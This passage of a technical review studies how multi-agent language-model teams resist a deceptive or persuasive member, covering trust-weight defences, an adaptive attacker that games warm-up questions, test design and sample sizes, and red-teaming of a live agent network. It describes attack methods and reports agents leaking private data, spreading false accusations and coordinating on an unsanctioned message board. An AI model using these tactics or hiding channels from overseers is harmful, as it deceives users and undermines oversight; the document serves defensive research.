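- **Warm-up.** Members first answer ten test questions. A member's weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% gives 0.64, and the weights then stay fixed.
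- **Occasional updates.** Everyone starts at 0.5. The owner adjusts the weights after a random 20% of the questions in the main task.
- **Both.** The warm-up sets the first weights, and occasional updates then correct them.

The fixed attacker argued for a wrong answer from the start. The adaptive attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up and answered those correctly. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the attacker's three positions and both sets of questions.

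| Model | No defence | Fixed attacker, updates | Fixed attacker, warm-up | Adaptive attacker, warm-up | Adaptive attacker, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

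Against the fixed attacker, the warm-up helped every model. The paper states that trust lowered the attacker's success rate for all of them, but its figures show that occasional updates made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse.

Against the adaptive attacker, the warm-up alone was much worse than no defence. With GPT-OSS-120B, it raised the attacker's success rate from 0.09 to 0.95. The equations predict a much smaller effect. If the honest members earn a weight of 0.64 and the attacker earns 1, the attacker's share of each honest member's attention in a complete graph of six rises from 0.20 to 0.28. At $\psi$ = 0.5, this raises its pull only from 0.17 to 0.22. The rest is probably due to the prompt's instruction to follow the most trusted peers even against a simple majority, which raised members' susceptibility along with the attacker's weight.

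Continued updates repaired much of the damage. Two models ended below their undefended rate, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 stayed above theirs, so for these three the combined defence was still worse than no defence against this attacker. Abedini and colleagues call the adaptive attack a worst case, since a real attacker wouldn't normally know which questions were tests. They did not try the attack against occasional updates alone, which have no warm-up to exploit.

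A different attack might defeat all three versions. The owner scores only the answer a member gives before hearing from its peers, so an adversary could give the right answer first on every question, keep an excellent record and switch to the false answer in round 1. Scoring the final answers as well would catch this, but it would also penalise the honest members the adversary had persuaded. A better signal would be how often a member's arguments move others from right answers to wrong ones, which the owner can measure on questions with known answers.

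### Cutting off suspected members

Some defences detect suspicious members from their messages and then change the graph. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes high-risk channels and isolates suspected groups. This reduced toxic content by 58% on GPT-4o, although toxic content is easier to recognise than a false claim. Isolation may also come too late, because members the attacker has already persuaded keep repeating its claim. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces suspected attackers with copies of the least suspicious-looking member and uses a language model to correct the messages of persuaded members. On commonsense questions with Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate after three rounds was 79.3% without a defence, 26.3% with the earlier detector G-Safeguard and 13.4% with INFA-GUARD. The Challenger and the Inspector, which had worked well in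 the three-member programming chain, barely helped here, at 72.8% and 76.3%. Replacing a member keeps its channels in place, which avoids the harm that cutting them can do if the detector is wrong. In a graph where every member has three neighbours, cutting one channel by mistake leaves two honest members without the third route they need to expose a lie.

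## Testing whether a team design contains a bad member

The warm-up trust weights of Abedini and colleagues made the team more vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. A designer who had tested them only against an attacker that lied from the start would have missed this and adopted them as a defence, so designers need to plan the test as carefully as the team.

### The test procedure

1. Run the team on every question without a deviant member. Store the opening answers, all messages and the verdict, then run it again from the same opening answers.
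2. Repeat the same questions with a deviant member in each position in turn, keeping the honest members' opening answers unchanged.
3. Do this with a member that is wrong but sincere, a careless one and a persuasive one.
4. Record separately how many of the deviant member's neighbours adopt its answer, how many other members do, and whether the verdict changes.
5. Compare designs that use the same number of tokens.

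The second clean run measures how often answers change by chance. If a member's final answer is right in 90% of runs, then 10% of the answers it gets right in one clean run will be wrong in the next. A test that compares one clean run with one attacked run would count these errors as successful attacks, so an attacker that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 0.10.

If members are identical, only one of each set of symmetric positions needs testing. In a complete graph, testing one position is enough, provided the software shuffles the order in which members read each other's answers. A star has two kinds of position, a two-way chain of six has three, and a one-way chain of six has six. If members have different models, roles or tools, each member needs its own test.

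The software can replace the sincere member's opening answer with a plausible wrong one and let the member revise it freely afterwards. It can corrupt a fixed share of the lines in each of the careless member's messages. The persuasive member should be told to defend, in every round, the same wrong answer the sincere member was given, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. The test should also record whether the sincere member returns to the right answer, since a team whose members ignore each other can resist an adversary but may fail to correct an honest mistake.

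Keeping the three measures of harm separate shows what to fix. In the petFood run, where all three harms occurred, lower trust in the adversary might have stopped the hub from adopting the claim. A vote on the opening answers would have produced the correct verdict, but all five members would still have been persuaded.

### Comparing designs at equal cost

A sparse graph uses fewer tokens per round, so comparing it with a denser one depends on how the designer uses the tokens saved. The table uses the Friedkin-Johnsen equations with $\psi$ = 0.9, equal attention and no weight on members' previous opinions. Token use is measured as the total number of messages read across all members.

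| Design | Rounds | Messages read | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph of six | 2 | 60 | 0.31 |
| Ring of six | 2 | 24 | 0.26 |
| Ring of six | 5 | 60 | 0.43 |
| Ring of fifteen | 2 | 60 | 0.09 |

With two rounds each, the ring of six looks slightly safer than the complete graph. If the designer uses the saving to run more rounds, the ring becomes less safe. Using it instead to expand the ring to fifteen members lowers the average pull to 0.09, but the adversary's two neighbours still move to 0.45, which is another reason to record neighbours separately.

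A real comparison should also count the tokens that members write, which would raise the total for the ring of fifteen above the figure in the table. It should include a vote without discussion, with as many members as the budget allows. If that vote is as accurate as the debate, the designer can remove the communication channels and avoid the risk they create.

### How many questions the test needs

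Suppose a designer wants to tell an attack success rate of 0.33 from one of 0.24, the rates for the complete graph and the leaf in Abedini and colleagues' experiments. The usual formula for the number of independent cases per design is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With $p_1$ = 0.33 and $p_2$ = 0.24,

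$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.221+0.182)}{0.0081}\approx 390,$$

or about 400 with a small margin. Telling a hub's 0.65 from the complete graph's 0.33 takes only about 35 cases, so a small test can identify a dangerous hub but can't rank the safer designs.

A team with five honest members produces 400 answers from 80 questions, but those answers are not independent. All five members face the same question, so a tempting wrong answer is likely to attract them all. They may run on the same model. They also read each other's messages, so one persuaded member can persuade the rest. When all five adopted petFood, their five wrong answers came from a single chain of events.

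The formula for a team's effective size also gives the number of independent cases, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two members' outcomes on the same question. At $\rho$ = 0.5, five answers count as 1.67 independent ones, so the test needs 240 questions instead of 80. At $\rho$ = 1, it needs 400. The designer can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot run. The software should calculate the final result's uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their answers, instead of individual answers.

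Repeating the same questions with different random choices doesn't show how much accuracy depends on which questions were chosen. *Persuasion from Within* ran 400 questions three times each and reported that accuracy under its strongest attack varied by 0.9 percentage points between repetitions. A different set of 400 questions could easily change that accuracy by two points or more. The attack lowered accuracy by over 40 points, so the paper's conclusion would hold with different questions, but distinguishing two designs that differ by three points would take a larger set.

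Testing both designs on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because the designer can compare the designs question by question. If outcomes under the two designs have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 120 questions instead of 240.

The full procedure still takes many model calls. With two clean runs and three kinds of deviant member, each question requires eight runs for a star and five for a complete graph, or 3,120 debates for 240 questions. With six members, three rounds after the opening answers and the same stored opening answers in every run, the test takes about 58,000 model calls. To reduce that number, testers can try the persuasive member in every position on a small set of questions, then run the full test only in the position where it does the most damage.

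### How tests make a team look safer than it is

A report should give each design's results both with and without an attacker, because neither final accuracy nor the size of the drop is enough to show how much the attacker changed. In a game where agents had to agree on a number, *Persuasion from Within* measured agreement in 45.8% of runs without an attacker and 14.0% with one. With Lee and colleagues' scoring filter added, those figures were 25.1% and 13.7%. The drop shrank from 32 points to 11 because the filter lowered agreement in the runs without an attacker, while agreement under attack did not improve.

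Averaging results over positions hides the positions where a bad member does the most damage. In the same game, the attacker had the largest effect when it was connected to every honest agent and none when it was connected to only one. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger groups that had already settled on a shared convention. Overturning the convention never took a larger share of committed dissenters when they were placed at hubs than when they were placed at random, and random placement never took a larger share than placing them among poorly connected members. In most settings, it also took more dissenters to overturn the convention in fully mixed populations than in networked ones, so a test on a complete graph can overstate the safety of a sparser team.

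Looking only at the worst position tends to overstate how vulnerable it is. Suppose six positions all have a true attack success rate of 0.30 and the designer tests each on 50 independent cases. The highest measured rate will average about 0.38 by chance alone. The designer should retest the worst position on new questions before redesigning the team around it.

An adversary may also be too weak to reveal a difference. *Persuasion from Within* tested six attackers against the same three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents on difficult multiple-choice questions. The honest agents' accuracy was 68.9% without an attacker. It fell to 60.1% under the weakest attacker, 42.8% under the strongest attacker from earlier work, and 25.4% under the attacker the researchers trained. A designer who tested with only the weakest attacker would have measured a loss of 8.8 points instead of 43.5.

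The scoring filter shows how much the choice of adversary matters when judging a defence. The filter worked well in Lee and colleagues' own tests, where the adversary sent answers to unrelated questions. Against the trained attacker, agents with the filter were right only 36.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% without an attack. The two sets of tests used different teams and questions, but an irrelevant answer is plainly an easier test than a persuasive one. Before comparing designs, the designer can pair the adversary with a single honest member. If the adversary rarely changes that member's answer, using it to test the team won't reveal much.

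Questions whose answers members are sure of have the same effect. In a team of six at $\psi$ = 0.5, with two possible answers, honest members keep the right answer if they start with less than 40% belief in the false one, whether the adversary is in a complete graph or at a leaf. Above 47%, they all switch in both designs. Only questions that put members' starting belief between these limits can show a difference between the designs. The designer should therefore include questions on which members disagree when working alone, and record stated probabilities as well as answers, because a member's probability can change without changing its answer.

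Results from one model family may not hold for another. The trained attacker in *Persuasion from Within* was the strongest of those compared on four of six models in the agreement game, but had no effect on Gemma 3 12B. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the order of hub, complete graph and leaf held across model families, while the attack success rates varied widely. A ranking of designs is therefore more likely to hold for a new model than the size of the differences, but only testing that model can confirm the ranking.

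### The same designs in three environments

Even the ranking of designs can change with the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 designs that differed in roles, communication graph and memory. The teams worked in a web browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. The attacker was a user who asked the team to do something harmful.

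The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed alone and in teams with four specialists. In the mesh, members communicate directly, without a coordinator. The last column shows success on ordinary browser tasks.

| Design | Browser, 100 harmful tasks | Code, 160 harmful tasks | Desktop, 44 harmful tasks | Ordinary browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 92.9 |
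| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 | 97.6 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 | 95.2 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 81.0 |

The star was the riskiest design in the browser, and the chain was the riskiest for code. These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The desktop ranking is much weaker evidence, because the star and the chain differ by only three tasks out of 44. The star and the mesh are also close for code, differing by five tasks out of 160.

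Hagag and colleagues suggest that the risk depends on how much of the request each member sees. In the browser star, a coordinator splits the request into small steps, and a specialist told to click a button may not see the harmful goal. Members of the mesh see the whole request, and the mesh refused 78% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage. In the coding chain, the work passes from design to code, review and testing, so a harmful request may look like an ordinary specification to later members.

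The division of roles mattered as much as the communication graph. In browser tasks, a coordinator with one executor completed 5% of the harmful tasks, while a coordinator with two specialists completed 38%. Shared memory had no consistent effect. In code tasks, it raised the completion rate for harmful tasks from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh, but each change amounts to only nine or ten tasks.

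Performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal these risks. The star completed more ordinary browser tasks than a single agent, but also three times as many harmful ones. Newer models resisted harmful tasks better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks under any division of roles, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. The researchers tested all six models in the browser, but only three on the desktop and two on code. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful coding tasks under any division of roles, so its coding results can't be used to determine which division is safer.

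The experiments had no bad member inside the team, and they measured refusal of harmful requests, not belief in false claims, so they don't show whether a star or a chain better limits a misleading member's influence. They are still a good reason not to assume that a ranking of team structures based on quiz questions will hold for agents that write code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, similarly warns that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, protocols and roles, and recommends that researchers state which of these they varied.

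### Attacks on a live network

Laboratory teams usually have a handful of members, a fixed communication graph and no memory of earlier tasks. Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents*, published in April 2026, describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents and no fixed graph. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and each acted for a person. They posted in a forum, sent direct messages and traded goods, and they had built up weeks of conversation history.

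In one test, a single message asked an agent to disclose private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

In another, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. In the averaging equations, a claim gets weaker as it passes through honest members, but here some of them invented details to support it. The calculated pull may therefore be too low for open discussions like this one.

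A third attack used three accounts that named each other as witnesses, so an agent that tried to check the story was referred back to the attacker. Many agents disclosed information, though some refused to treat the accounts' agreement as proof. If outsiders can register accounts, a test with one deviant member in one position is not demanding enough.

Resistance spread through the network too. One agent wrote a statement about privacy, and others later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Agents with memory may do better in a second test simply because they remember the first, so the designer should restore the same saved memory before each run or report the order of the runs.

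These are case studies without success rates, so they show what can happen but not how often. In another post, Microsoft contrasts Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly immune to hidden instructions in a simulated marketplace, with GPT-5, which struggled in the network. Both the model and the setting differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the network.

### Checking the channels that exist

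A test of the planned communication graph is valid only if members use no other channels. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated on a shared, unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) put the number at about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments.

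Shared memory can also connect members that have no channel between them in the diagram. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, recommend enforcing boundaries between members through the system's structure instead of relying on prompts. In a ring, for example, the software should deliver messages only to neighbours and give each member separate storage.

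A designer can check for unplanned channels by adding a different nonsense word to each member's opening message and then searching every member's prompts for those words. After one exchange in a ring of six, each word should appear only in the prompts of its author and the author's two neighbours. If it appears anywhere else, the team has an unplanned channel. This search covers only text that reaches a recorded prompt, so the designer also has to check which files, tools and network addresses two members can both use. Microsoft recommends recording which agent told what to whom during normal operation, because an intermediary can rewrite a request and leave no trace of the agent that started it.
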